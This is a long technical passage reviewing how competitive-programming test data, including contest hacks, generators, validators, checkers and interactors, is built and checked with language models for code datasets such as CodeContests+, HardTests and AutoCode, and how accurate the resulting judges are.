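*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collected hacks as test data. It found 1,002,339 hack attempts from 1,647 contests through the Codeforces API, of which 393,382 succeeded. The paper gives the success rate as 42.1%, but its counts make it 39.2%. Another 15.4% of the attempts failed because the input was invalid, which suggests how many bad tests a judge without a validator would accept.

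The interface shortens long inputs, which made 104,765 successful hacks impossible to reproduce, so Hort and Moonen dropped them. That left 288,617 hacks for 5,578 problems, about 52 per problem. The dropped hacks probably include most hacks against slow programs, since hacking a slow program usually takes an input near the maximum size.

Most hacks in the dataset don't include the program they broke. Codeforces forbids crawlers from collecting the source code of submissions, so Hort and Moonen searched for the targets in an older dataset of 3.4 million programs, published in 2018. They found only 2,196, fewer than one per hundred hacks. A hack without its target can still be a useful test input, but nobody can confirm that it works or learn which mistake it exploits. For example, a pair of strings that collides under one contestant's hash base and modulus is an ordinary input for everyone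 else's program.

A problem's hacks also depend on its pretests, since weak pretests leave many easy hacks and thorough ones may leave none.

### A language model as the hacker

*CodeHacker* avoids the shortage of matched programs by producing new hacks. It starts from about 6,000 submissions that are labeled wrong but pass the tests in CodeContests+. For each one, a language model receives the problem statement and the program, and looks for an input that the validator accepts, the reference solution passes, and the submission fails.

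A hack is worthless if the judge is faulty, so the model first attacks its own validator and checker. To attack the checker, it writes wrong outputs that resemble right ones, to see whether the checker accepts them, and right outputs that differ from the stored answer, to see whether the checker rejects them. The model rewrites the checker after each successful attack and stops after a set number of failed attacks in a row. Because the model could be mistaken about which outputs are right, it uses only tiny inputs and writes out its reasoning, and a second model checks the result.

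After the small test runs and Python calculations described earlier, three generators build the actual hack:

| Generator | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Stress test | Random inputs, mostly large, and structures such as very deep trees |
| Language model | An input for the specific mistake, written as a C++ generator |
| Anti-hash | Colliding strings for programs with a fixed base and modulus |

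The anti-hash generator uses the birthday search for small moduli. For large ones, it looks for collisions using short vectors in a lattice, which standard algorithms can often find.

In one of the developers' examples, the program must write a number N as the sum of four different positive integers, three of which are products of two different primes. The target always prints 6, 10, 14 and N − 30. This fails when N is 36, 40 or 44, because N − 30 repeats one of the other three numbers. If N can be as large as 200,000, random tests hit one of these values about once in 67,000 tries, but a reader of the code can find them by setting N − 30 equal to 6, 10 and 14.

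The stress generator found the mistake in a different program, written for a problem that asks for the largest set of numbers from 1 to n whose factorials multiply to a perfect square. The program uses the remainder of n divided by 4 and a few extra tests to guess which numbers to leave out. It works for many small values of n but fails when n is 998,787.

How often the hacks succeeded depended heavily on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering:

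| Model | Success rate with reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.83% | 23.76% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.40% | not reported |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.37% | 20.06% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 35.65% | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.64% | 10.00% |

*CodeHacker* concludes that hacking is a reasoning task. People who hack by hand describe it similarly. For example, the Codeforces user TheScrasse found it harder to break one program with a fixed hash than to solve the problem.

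The model matters more than the parts built around it. With GPT-5-Mini, removing the chance to revise a failed attempt lowered the success rate from 51.40% to 46.60%, and removing any other part lowered it by less than two points. The anti-hash generator applied to 0.4% of the submissions and broke all of those. Removing it lowered the success rate by the same 0.4 points, so the other generators apparently couldn't break these programs.

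### What the hacks changed

The developers measured the effect of each step on 1,000 problems that need a checker:

| Tests and tools | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ as published | 82.18% | 95.34% |
| With the repaired validators | 82.08% | 95.50% |
| With the repaired checkers too | 84.04% | 96.62% |
| With the hacks too | 96.05% | 96.38% |

Removing invalid inputs made the judge slightly worse at rejecting wrong programs, which is the masking effect described earlier. The repaired checkers reduced both kinds of error. The hacks had by far the largest effect, cutting the share of wrong programs accepted from 16% to 4%.

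Part of that improvement, like AetherCode's perfect scores, follows from how the tests were built, because the hacks targeted the same kind of wrong program that is counted in the table.

The developers also ran the new tests on programs freshly written by language models, which is a fairer trial. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and that of Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. The new tests rejected about 2% of DeepSeek's previously passing programs and 7% of Qwen's. These programs have no official verdicts, so some of the rejections could be mistakes. The developers also point out that GPT-5-Mini overtook Gemini-3.0-Flash, but the two were only 0.2 points apart both before and after.

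### Is a lower acceptance rate a correction?

The hacks also lowered the share of supposedly correct programs that were accepted from 96.62% to 96.38%, a drop of about one program in 400. *CodeHacker* calls this a correction, arguing that the newly rejected programs had hidden bugs. Some hacks, checkers or reference solutions could instead be wrong.

Accepted programs contain enough bugs to make the first explanation plausible. Hort and Moonen cite a study in which Liu and colleagues ran random tests on 541,552 accepted programs for 939 problems, found wrong programs for 43.1% of the problems, and published 3,043 of the wrong programs. The published programs alone make up 0.56% of those tested, more than twice the drop in the table.

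But the developers' own check doesn't settle the question, because it covered only programs already labelled wrong. Experts inspected 600 randomly chosen hacks, all of which made their target programs fail. The disputed programs are the ones labelled correct that the new tests reject, and the developers don't report inspecting any of them.

The sample is also consistent with about 0.5% of the hacks being invalid. If 30 of 6,000 hacks were invalid, each for a different problem out of 2,000, and each rejected a sixth of the correct programs for its problem, they would explain the whole drop.

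The second of the three conditions for a hack is weak when a problem has only one right answer. The expected output then comes from the reference solution itself, so that solution passes unless it crashes or runs out of time. If it gives a wrong answer on the new input, correct programs fail and the hack still counts as a success.

A repaired checker can also be too strict. In one of the developers' examples, the problem asks for a phone number split into groups of two or three digits, separated by hyphens. The old checker deleted all spaces before checking the output, so it accepted "1 2-34". The new one rejects any output line that contains a space, even if the space comes after the last group. Most contest checkers ignore a space at the end of a line, so this one may reject correct programs.

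The developers also apply the correction argument to a larger gap, between their acceptance rate of about 96% and the roughly 99% of some older datasets on ordinary problems. The argument is much weaker there, because hacks account for only 0.16 points of the gap and most of it already existed in CodeContests+.

A direct test would be to have experts look for bugs in some of the newly rejected programs. An easier one is to run all the other accepted programs for the same problem on the input that caused the rejection. If one program in 50 fails, it probably has a bug, but if 20 fail, the input, the checker or the reference solution is more likely to be wrong.

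## How do language models write generators, validators and checkers?

The TACO researchers asked GPT-4 for test inputs and got short ones that could break a problem's constraints. Later projects instead ask the model to write a generator, a validator and a checker, much as contest organisers do. A pipeline runs these programs and sends error messages back to the model. He and colleagues paid an average of 23 cents per problem for the language model, or about $6,000 for a dataset of 26,600 problems.

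At that scale nobody can read all the code, so a pipeline needs other evidence that each program is right. The pipelines differ mainly in the evidence they use.

### Generators

In CodeContests+, the model sees only the problem statement. It lists the constraints, guesses which mistakes contestants will make, and writes one testlib generator that can produce tests to expose them. Because the model chooses the generator's parameters, it also writes about 20 commands for running it, which produce inputs from small to the largest size, including some with special structures. Wang and colleagues adapted testlib so that the model makes fewer compilation errors and calls fewer nonexistent functions.

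As in the organisers' scripts, adding a meaningless label to the end of a command changes the seed. Running every command once gives 25 tests per problem on average, and running each one five times gives 98. Each extra round adds only about 18 tests, probably because some commands, such as one for the smallest input, produce the same test whatever the seed.

A generator can produce valid inputs and still not do what its author intended. Wang and colleagues show one for a Codeforces problem about a garden, a grid of squares with flowers and up to seven buildings. One parameter sets where the buildings go, and its values include "line" and "block". Both values run identical code, which fills the first row from the left and continues in the second only when the first is full. In a garden 20 squares wide, "block" therefore puts all seven buildings in a line. A validator accepts these inputs,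 and no other step in the pipeline checks for such a mistake.

HardTestGen, which He and colleagues first released under the name HardTests, combines four kinds of input:

| Kind | What the model writes | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMGen | Short inputs that imitate the samples, at most 300 characters each | 10 |
| RPGen | One function that returns a random input within the constraints | 20 |
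| SPGen | One function for each category of output, such as YES and NO | 10 per function |
| HackGen | One function for each situation in which a flawed program would fail | 10 per function |

SPGen replaces RPGen when the answers fall into a few categories. Suppose the rules in the task-ordering problem could contain a cycle, and a program only had to print YES if a valid order exists and NO otherwise. With 1,000 tasks and 2,000 random rules, a cycle is practically certain, so a program that always prints NO would pass almost every random test. SPGen avoids this by having the model write one function that generates inputs with a valid order and another that generates inputs without one.

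For HackGen, the model first describes several flawed programs, such as a brute-force search or a textbook method that ignores one of the constraints. It then identifies cases where they would fail and writes a generator function for each. He et al. give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks up to the root from each node. This is fast in random trees, where the root is only a few steps away, but takes about 20 billion steps in a tree that is a single chain of 200,000 nodes.

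The flawed programs play the same role as the wrong solutions that organisers write on purpose. But the model only describes them and the pipeline doesn't run them, so nothing confirms that a HackGen input makes any program fail.

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model an accepted solution as well as the problem statement. The model estimates how fast the solution is, identifies slower methods a contestant might try, and writes two generators, one for 80 regular inputs and one for 20 corner cases. The instructions suggest inputs for different types of problem, such as numbers with as many divisors as possible for problems about divisors. For trees, they suggest a chain, a star, and a binary tree with each point replaced by a chain of about √n points.

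Some of this advice is risky. The list of corner cases for trees includes an empty tree, with n = 0, and Fu and colleagues count "invalid inputs" among the characteristics of corner cases. Most contest statements guarantee that n is at least 1, so a model that follows the list without checking the statement will produce invalid tests.

AutoCode starts from the exhaustive, random and worst-case inputs described earlier. Zhou and colleagues then remove invalid and duplicate inputs and choose final tests that vary in size, structure and difficulty. Selection matters because each test adds to the time needed to judge every submission, and because thousands of tiny inputs could otherwise displace the few large ones.

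*X-Coder* has the model use an existing generator library. Testlib provides random numbers and reads parameters, but the model still has to write the code that builds a tree or a graph. Libraries for test data typically offer such structures as ready-made functions, which leaves less code for the model to get wrong. The model still has to specify the constraints of the particular problem, such as a limit of three neighbours per vertex.

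### Validators

In CodeContests+, the model that wrote the generator receives the validator's error messages, such as "The rules contain a cycle", along with any compilation errors and timeouts. The model revises the generator and its commands until every input passes.

The validator needs a check too, because the model that writes the generator follows the validator's error messages. Wang and colleagues run the validator on the sample inputs, which should pass. This check can miss a validator that is too strict. Suppose the validator's limit for n is 2,000 instead of 200,000. The samples are small, so they still pass, but every large test fails. If the model follows the error message, it shrinks its tests until all of them pass. The final tests are valid but too small, so slow programs pass them.

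The samples also can't show that a validator has overlooked a constraint. He et al. try to prevent this by telling the model that whatever follows the words "it is guaranteed that" is exactly what it must check. In one of their examples, the input gives the lengths of n sticks that cannot form a polygon, and the task is to find one more stick that makes a polygon possible. The validator must check that the original sticks can't form a polygon, which is true if the longest is at least as long as all the others combined.

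He and colleagues also let the model skip a constraint that would take too long to check or make the code too complicated. In another of their examples, the input describes a hidden arrangement of the numbers from 1 to n. For each position, it gives the sum of the smaller numbers that come earlier, and the program must recover the arrangement. The validator would have to solve the problem to check that some arrangement fits the input. They say it can skip this check because a generator can easily start from a real arrangement.

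That is true of generators, but in LLMGen the model writes inputs directly. It could write an input with n = 3 and the sums 0, 3, 0. The second sum can only be 3 if the first number is 3 and the second is larger, which is impossible. The validator would accept this input, and only the later comparison between human solutions could remove it.

AutoCode tests its validators on more than the sample inputs. The model writes 40 inputs, of which 10 are valid and 30 are invalid but would become valid with a small change. It then writes three validators, and the pipeline keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly.

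Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a Codeforces problem, *Perpendicular Segments*. The input gives the width X and height Y of a box and a length K. The program must find two perpendicular segments inside the box, with whole-number coordinates, each at least K long. The statement guarantees that an answer exists. In a 4 by 4 box, the diagonal is about 5.66 long, so K = 5 is valid and K = 6 is not.

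The table shows three possible validators. The loosest checks only that the numbers are within their limits. Another also checks that K is no longer than the diagonal of the box. The correct one instead compares K with the diagonal of a square whose side is the shorter side of the box, because both segments have to fit.

| X, Y, K | Truth | Limits only | Diagonal of the box | Diagonal of the square |
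|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5 | valid | valid | valid | valid |
| 3, 4, 4 | valid | valid | valid | valid |
| 0, 4, 1 | invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| 4, 4, 6 | invalid | **valid** | invalid | invalid |
| 3, 4, 5 | invalid | **valid** | **valid** | invalid |
| *Correct* | | *3 of 5* | *4 of 5* | *5 of 5* |

Only the last input distinguishes the two better validators. A 3 by 4 box has a diagonal of exactly 5, so one segment of length 5 fits, but a second one at a right angle to it does not. If the model tests only square boxes, the two validators get the same score, and the pipeline may keep the wrong one.

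Choosing among three candidate validators works well against coding mistakes. If each validator has an independent 10% chance of such a mistake and the 40 inputs reveal it, all three are faulty in only about one in 1,000 problems. Choosing among candidates helps much less when the model overlooks a constraint. The same model writes the validators, the inputs and the labels, so if it misses the constraint each time, all three validators will get a perfect score.

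Instead of using a validator, Klear-CodeTest runs two accepted solutions on each input and keeps the input if their outputs agree. Both solutions must also stay within the problem's time and memory limits, which can expose an input that is far too large. Any failure goes back to the model, which revises the generator. After two rounds of revision, about 80% of the problems had usable tests. A third round added few more, so Fu and colleagues stop at three.

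Comparing the outputs of only two programs is a weak way to detect invalid inputs. If an input makes 10% of correct programs misbehave in different ways, two programs will expose it 19% of the time, while the 30 programs used for CodeContests would expose it 96% of the time. If n = 0 in the task-ordering problem, two programs will probably both print nothing, so the input stays in the tests. A correct program that tries to read a first task without checking whether there is one would crash and get no reward.

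### Expected outputs

Pipelines usually get the expected output for each input by running a human solution. CodeContests+ runs one solution that the contest judge accepted. HardTestGen runs up to eight, preferring those from more reliable sources, and looks for two whose outputs are equivalent on more than 90% of the inputs. Klear-CodeTest gets the output from the same two solutions that it uses to check the input.

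Using fewer programs makes it more likely that invalid inputs are kept, but also that difficult ones are. If each accepted solution has a 5% chance of failing on a tricky input, two solutions both get it right 90% of the time, compared with the 21% calculated earlier for 30. HardTestGen also doesn't require the solutions to agree on every input, so a few invalid inputs don't disqualify an otherwise good problem.

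When a problem has several right answers, a pipeline needs a checker to compare two solutions' outputs. In HardTestGen, the model writes this checker as a function that takes the input and two outputs and checks whether the outputs are equivalent. The pipeline uses it first to compare the human solutions and later to judge submissions.

The comparison is also a partial test of the function. In the task-ordering problem, the counting method and depth-first search produce different valid orders. If the function wrongly requires identical orders, it will treat the outputs of two programs using these methods as different on most inputs. But two of the eight programs may use the same method and print the same order. They would satisfy the 90% rule, and the overly strict function would stay in the dataset.

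### Checkers

The CodeContests+ model first decides whether a problem has several right answers, usually from a phrase such as "output any one of them". If so, it writes its own checker, and otherwise it chooses one of eight ready-made checkers.

To test the checker, the pipeline runs it on the sample from the statement, using the sample output as both the contestant's output and the stored answer. If the checker rejects this, it must be wrong, and the model tries again. Wang and colleagues chose this test because the most common mistake is to reject correct answers. But the test doesn't catch a checker that compares the contestant's order with the stored one, or one that accepts everything.

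AutoCode chooses a checker the same way it chooses a validator, from three candidates and with 40 test cases. Each case has the same four parts as a checker test in Polygon. The contestant's output should look plausible but may contain a mistake. For the four tasks in the earlier example, a good case would have the output "2 2 3 4" and the verdict "wrong answer", because it catches a checker that doesn't look for repeated tasks. In Polygon, an author who knows the problem decides the expected verdict, but in AutoCode the model does, so a misunderstanding of the output rules can affect both the checkers and their tests.

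Fu and colleagues use a second pass instead. They ask a model to write the checker as a Python script, then give the script back to a model with the problem statement and the examples. The model looks for mistakes in the logic and boundary cases, and for outputs that would crash the script, then corrects the code. Most of its changes make the validity checks stricter or the numerical tolerances more sensible. Because the model reads the script without running it, this review can find a missing condition but is less reliable for mistakes that show only in the script's results.

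Such a review could easily miss a practical weakness in their template, whose script receives the input, the output and the stored answer as command-line arguments. Linux limits a single argument to 128 kilobytes, but an ordering of 200,000 tasks takes about 1.3 megabytes. On the largest tests, the judge could not start the script in the ordinary way and would have to pass the text differently, for example by calling the checking function from inside a running Python program.

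In ScaleBox, Zheng and colleagues have a model write only the checkers and use the tests that a dataset already has. The model reads the problem and decides whether exact match is enough. If not, it classifies the problem as having either several valid outputs or a numerical tolerance, then writes a checker for it. The pipeline runs the checker, which must accept a reference solution's output and reject empty outputs and outputs known to be wrong. If the checker fails, it is discarded and the model writes another.

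The empty output would expose the faulty checker from the first section, which only checks for a B printed before its A. The checker that doesn't test for repeated tasks is harder to catch, because the known wrong outputs would have to include one that repeats a task.

The reference solution reveals a hidden requirement to match the stored answer only if its output differs from that answer. ScaleBox also can't correct the model when it wrongly classifies a problem as needing only an exact match, because ScaleBox never writes a checker for that problem.

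In *Solvita*, checkers receive only the input and the contestant's output, not a reference answer. They therefore can't require the output to match a stored answer, and a wrong stored answer can't affect the verdict. Checking loses nothing for the task-ordering problem, since the checker needs only the rules. For the heaviest-route problem, the checker could find the best weight on small inputs by brute force, but on large ones it may have to accept any valid route, even if a heavier one exists.

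### Interactors

CodeContests+ left out interactive problems, but AutoCode includes them. The model creates altered versions of the reference solution by making small changes, such as replacing "<" with "≤", leaving out a check or starting a count one too early. It then writes three interactors, and the pipeline runs the reference solution and the altered programs against each. The pipeline gives priority to interactors that accept the reference solution and, among those, picks the one that rejects the most altered programs.

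One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is *Guess The Tree*, in which a program must discover a hidden tree by asking about pairs of points. The reference solution sorts the points into groups and gives each group a label. An altered version compares a point's number with a group's label instead of comparing two labels. It still works on the sample but fails on many other trees, so an interactor that rejects it must hide a more complicated tree than the sample's.

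The method assumes that the altered programs are wrong, but some small changes leave a program correct. Suppose a guessing game uses numbers from 1 to 100 and the statement allows ten guesses. The reference solution needs at most seven. An altered version that makes its first guess twice needs at most eight, so it is still correct. An interactor that mistakenly allows only seven guesses would accept the reference solution and reject the altered one, so it would score higher than an interactor that follows the statement. Running a second correct solution that uses all ten guesses would expose the mistake.

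### Revision with labelled submissions

*CodeContests-O* runs its new tests on submissions already labelled correct or wrong and uses the results to revise the tests, whereas most of the other pipelines use such results only for evaluation. If many correct submissions fail a test, the input is probably invalid, the stored output is wrong or the checker is too strict. If a wrong submission passes every test, the tests lack a case, and the model can look for an input that breaks that program.

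Such a pipeline may remove a good test if a submission is wrongly labelled "correct". The looping program from the section on time limits would get this label because it passed the organisers' tests. If the pipeline relied on every label, it would classify the long chain on which this program is too slow as a faulty test and might remove it. Counting how many submissions labelled "correct" fail a test reduces this risk, because one failure is weaker evidence of a faulty test than failures by half of the submissions.

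As with AetherCode, only fresh submissions can then give a fair measure of the tests.

### What the pipelines rely on

| Pipeline | Main evidence of correctness | What people must have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | The samples and one accepted solution | Statement, samples, a solution |
| HardTestGen | Two human solutions that agree | Statement, several solutions |
| AutoCode | Cases labelled by the model, and a reference solution | Statement, a solution |
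| Klear-CodeTest | Two accepted solutions that agree | Statement, at least two solutions |
| CodeContests-O | Results on labelled submissions | Correct and wrong submissions |
| ScaleBox (checkers only) | A reference solution and known wrong outputs | Statement, tests, a solution |
| Solvita (checkers) | The rules in the statement | Statement |
| X-Coder | Agreement among programs written by a model | Nothing, the problems are machine-written |

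Human solutions are the most widely used evidence, and old problems have plenty of them. Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 problems have a public statement and a public solution. But He and colleagues found no correct program for about a third of the problems they collected, and excluded those problems. They list better methods for such problems as future work.

A new problem has no submissions, but a model can still write its generators and validators because these depend only on the statement. Checkers that need no reference answer and AutoCode's labelled cases also work without submissions. A brute-force solution can supply the expected outputs for small inputs, and a vote among several fast programs can supply them for large ones. The model can also write wrong solutions or alter a correct one, as organisers do, to check whether the tests reject them.

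These methods work best on problems that the model can solve. Zhou and colleagues found that about 4.2% of the problems their model invented were solvable but too hard for the model. If the model's reference solution is wrong, AutoCode's cross-check with brute force usually discards the problem, even when the statement is sound. A dataset built this way will therefore contain few problems just beyond the model's ability, which may be the most useful for training.

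On a new problem, the sample tests are the only evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reading of the statement, and only if a person wrote them. When a model invents the problem, it also writes the samples, which Zhou and colleagues list among the things that models still do badly. A pipeline could give the statement alone to a different model, have it write its own validator and solution, and investigate every disagreement between the two models' versions. This would imitate a tester who reads the problem for the first time, and would reveal many unclear statements, but not those that both models misread in the same way.

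## How accurate are the machine-written judges?

Nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers take submissions that a contest has already judged, run them on the rebuilt tests and count how often the two verdicts agree. Agreement rates for a single dataset can differ by more than 40 percentage points, depending on who ran the experiment.

### CodeContests and its replacement

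Wang and colleagues used the 10,166 CodeContests problems that had at least 10 correct and 10 wrong submissions. They took up to 100 of each kind per problem, for a total of 1.72 million submissions. They calculated the true positive and true negative rates for each problem, because an average can't show whether the errors are spread evenly or a few problems are completely broken.

In the original CodeContests, the tests for more than 4,000 problems, about 40%, accepted at most a tenth of the correct submissions and rejected at least nine tenths of the wrong ones. Such tests reject almost every submission, so a model can hardly ever earn a reward on these problems. Wang and colleagues found that the main causes were invalid inputs and a lack of checkers for problems with several right answers.

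Both rates reached 90% on almost twice as many problems in CodeContests+ with 98 tests per problem as in CodeContests with about the same number of tests. Even the smallest version of CodeContests+, with 25 tests per problem, had over 80% more such problems than CodeContests. Quadrupling the number of tests therefore added little, and most of the improvement probably came from valid inputs and checkers.

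The 90% threshold is less reliable for problems with few submissions. A judge that wrongly rejects a fifth of all correct programs has less than a 1% chance of reaching the threshold by luck with 100 correct submissions, but a 38% chance with 10. Some problems Wang and colleagues selected for a high-quality subset, CodeContests+HQ, may therefore have worse tests than their scores suggest.

### Five sets of tests on the same problems

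Zhou and colleagues compared their AutoCode tests, written with OpenAI's o3, to those in four older datasets. They used 7,538 problems that appear in all four datasets, with 13 correct and 13 wrong human submissions for each problem.

| Tests | Consistency | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
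| TACO | 80.7% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 81.0% | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% |

Among the four older datasets, the ones that accept fewer wrong programs also reject more correct ones. Judges that reject every submission would produce this pattern, because they never accept a wrong program. If 40% of the CodeContests judges did this, the overall false positive rate of 7.7% would mean a rate of almost 13% among the other 60%. AutoCode is the only set with lower error rates of both kinds, and each is about half the lowest rate among the older datasets.

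The margins of error that Zhou and colleagues report, at most 0.3 points, are probably too small. They match a calculation that treats every submission as independent, but the 13 correct submissions for a problem share one judge and tend to fail together. The true margin for the false negative rate could be about one point. A margin that large would make the order of TACO and HardTests uncertain, but AutoCode's lead is far larger than one point.

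### Why the measurements disagree

*CodeHacker* reports much higher acceptance rates for the same older datasets. The table gives the share of correct submissions accepted, then the share of wrong submissions rejected. The first column of results is 100% minus the error rates above.

| Tests | Zhou and colleagues | *CodeHacker*, ordinary problems | *CodeHacker*, problems that need a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
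| CodeContests | 53.7% / 92.3% | 99.0% / 76.3% | 84.7% / 77.7% |
| TACO | 73.1% / 88.5% | 96.5% / 83.7% | 82.7% / 85.5% |
| HardTests | 74.2% / 87.9% | 98.3% / 79.3% | 86.6% / 75.4% |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% / 91.4% | 96.0% / 85.7% | 96.6% / 84.0% |

*CodeHacker* removed every invalid input before running any submissions. This helps CodeContests most, since more than a quarter of its inputs are invalid. It also ends the masking effect described earlier, which partly explains why the share of wrong programs rejected is much lower in the *CodeHacker* columns.

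For problems with several right answers, the team also used its own repaired checkers to judge every dataset. CodeContests and TACO have no checkers, so anyone using them as downloaded would get worse results than the last column shows. The figures therefore measure the quality of the test inputs after everything else has been repaired.

The submissions and problems also differed. *CodeHacker* used only C++ programs, with the Codeforces compiler settings, while CodeContests also contains Python programs, which more often run out of time on a different machine. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that appear in all four older datasets.

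For CodeContests+, the repairs explain very little of the gap. In the *CodeHacker* experiment, even with its published validators and checkers, it accepted 95.34% of correct submissions on the problems that need a checker. Zhou and colleagues say invalid inputs often cause false negatives, but almost all inputs in CodeContests+ are valid.

One possible explanation is that Zhou and colleagues ran the older datasets without their checkers. If a quarter of the problems have several right answers and exact match rejects nearly every correct program on them, an acceptance rate of 96% would fall to about 72%, close to the measured 68.4%. Similarly, He and colleagues, who created HardTests, found that it accepted 93.0% of correct human submissions, compared with 74.2% in the table. The sizes of these gaps fit the explanation but don't prove it, and differences in language and problems may account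 for part of them.

### Recent problems and programs written by models

Zhou and colleagues also tested AutoCode on 720 recent Codeforces problems, including interactive ones. For each problem they used 33 programs written by various language models, a quarter of which Codeforces had accepted. With tests written by GPT-5, AutoCode agreed with the official verdicts 98.7% of the time.

Part of the improvement from 91.1% comes from the different mix of submissions. If the error rates had stayed the same and only a quarter of the programs were correct, consistency would be 93.7%. The rest may come from the stronger model that wrote the tests, or from testing on new programs instead of old human ones. The older pipelines' code for generating data isn't public, so Zhou and colleagues couldn't run those pipelines on these problems, and there is no figure to compare with.

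AutoCode's errors were concentrated in a small number of problems. It got all 33 verdicts right on 85.6% of the problems and at most three wrong on 97.1%. About 21 problems had four or more wrong verdicts.

Zhou and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time:

| Part removed | Consistency | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Exhaustive small inputs | 98.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
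| Random and extreme inputs | 98.4% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Inputs that slow programs down | 98.6% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Optimised instructions to the model | 98.0% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Choosing the best of three validators | not given | not given | 1.3% |
| Choosing the best of three checkers | not given | not given | 1.4% |

Only the change in instructions had an effect clearly larger than the margins of error, which are 0.1 to 0.4 points. The 720 problems have about 5,900 correct programs, so choosing among three validators saved about 6 of them, and choosing among three checkers saved about 12. Zhou and colleagues say the selection steps help weaker models avoid logical errors, so their effect might be larger with a model weaker than GPT-5.

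### Weak programmers and strong ones

He and colleagues compared their HardTests with TACO and CodeContests on programs written by three language models and by humans. Each model wrote 10 programs for each of 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder. The human programs, also 10 per problem, were submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. He and colleagues got new official verdicts for the model-written programs by submitting them to Codeforces or running AtCoder's published tests.

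The table gives precision, then recall, each averaged over four difficulty levels with equal weight. CodeContests has very few AtCoder problems, so He and colleagues reproduced its mutation method for the AtCoder problems.

| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 61.0% / 79.0% | 51.6% / 86.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | 70.2% / 78.9% | 61.8% / 89.6% | 81.5% / 95.4% |
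| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 75.4% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| People | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

HardTests has the best recall in every row and the best precision on model-written programs, but TACO is more precise on human submissions. At the easiest level, TACO accepted about 3 wrong human submissions for every 100 correct ones in the sample, and HardTests accepted about 7.

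He et al. think HardTests does better on model-written programs because these are more often too slow. Among the wrong programs, 30.0% of the model-written ones failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the human-written ones. The large inputs in HardTests catch many of these slow programs, while the tests in TACO and CodeContests are mostly small.

The difference is greatest for the weakest model on the hardest problems. For every correct program by this 7-billion-parameter model, CodeContests' tests accepted about eight wrong ones, TACO's about four and HardTests' fewer than one. This group probably had few correct programs, so the ratios are rough.

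He and colleagues also tested the effect of adding their kinds of input in stages. With only the short inputs that the language model wrote directly, precision on the smallest model's programs was 42.4%. Adding random inputs from generators raised it to 64.7%, and then adding inputs designed to break flawed methods raised it to 79.2%. Recall fell by only 0.6 points. In AutoCode's ablation, removing any one kind of input made much less difference, perhaps because the remaining kinds caught most of the same errors.

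### Tests revised with labelled submissions

In the *CodeContests-O* pipeline, GPT-5 revised its tests for each problem based on which labelled submissions they misjudged. The pipeline stopped revising once the tests accepted 95% of the correct submissions and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, or after three revisions.

*CodeContests-O* reports results on about 11 million submissions:

| Tests | Correct accepted | Wrong rejected |
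|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | not stated clearly | 81.52% |
| HardTests | 68.06% | 89.17% |
| CodeContests+, about 97 tests per problem | below 89.37% | 89.35% |
| CodeContests-O, before revision | 86.04% | 89.42% |
| CodeContests-O, after three revisions | 89.37% | 90.89% |

The three revisions raised the first rate by 3.3 points and the second by 1.5. The final tests average only 40 per problem, but they reject slightly more wrong programs than the largest version of CodeContests+.

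The same submissions guided the revisions and produced the final scores, so the scores may be too high. With about 900 submissions per problem, the model can't easily fit its tests to each one, but it can still learn which mistakes are common among them.

The final acceptance rate is below the 95% target, so the tests for many problems never reached it. Some of those problems may have faulty tests or checkers, and others may have submissions with wrong labels, which revising the tests can't fix.

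### Checkers on their own

The results so far mix errors in the inputs with errors in the checkers. Zheng and colleagues measured checkers separately for ScaleBox. They compared machine-written and human-written checkers for 27 difficult AetherCode problems that need one, using 269 correct and 260 wrong submissions.

| Model that wrote the checkers | Correct accepted | Wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|
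| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 84.2% |

The differences between the models are less certain than they look, because there are only about 10 correct submissions per problem. An acceptance rate of 96.3% means 10 correct submissions were rejected, which could all be due to one bad checker. A rate of 90.0% means 27 were rejected, which could be due to about three.

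All four models were worse at rejecting wrong submissions than at accepting correct ones. This fits how the pipeline selects checkers, since it has a reference solution to catch checkers that are too strict but only a few known wrong outputs to catch ones that are too loose. Submissions that crash or run out of time fail whatever the checker does, so if the 260 wrong submissions include any of these, the checkers are worse at recognising wrong outputs than the table suggests.

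Zheng and colleagues asked each model for up to 20 checkers per problem and scored only those that passed the pipeline's own tests. Fu and colleagues instead counted how many problems got a usable checker. They generated 100 tests for each of 700 problems that need a checker, and called a checker valid if it passed more than 95% of them. The first attempt produced valid checkers for 334 problems (48%). After a model reviewed and corrected the code, the number rose to 426 (61%).

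A dataset builder would have to discard the roughly two fifths of these problems that failed, or try again. Bad checkers may not explain every failure, since an invalid input or a wrong reference solution can also cause one. If the tests contain only correct outputs, the 61% that passed may also include checkers that are too loose.

### Models compared with people

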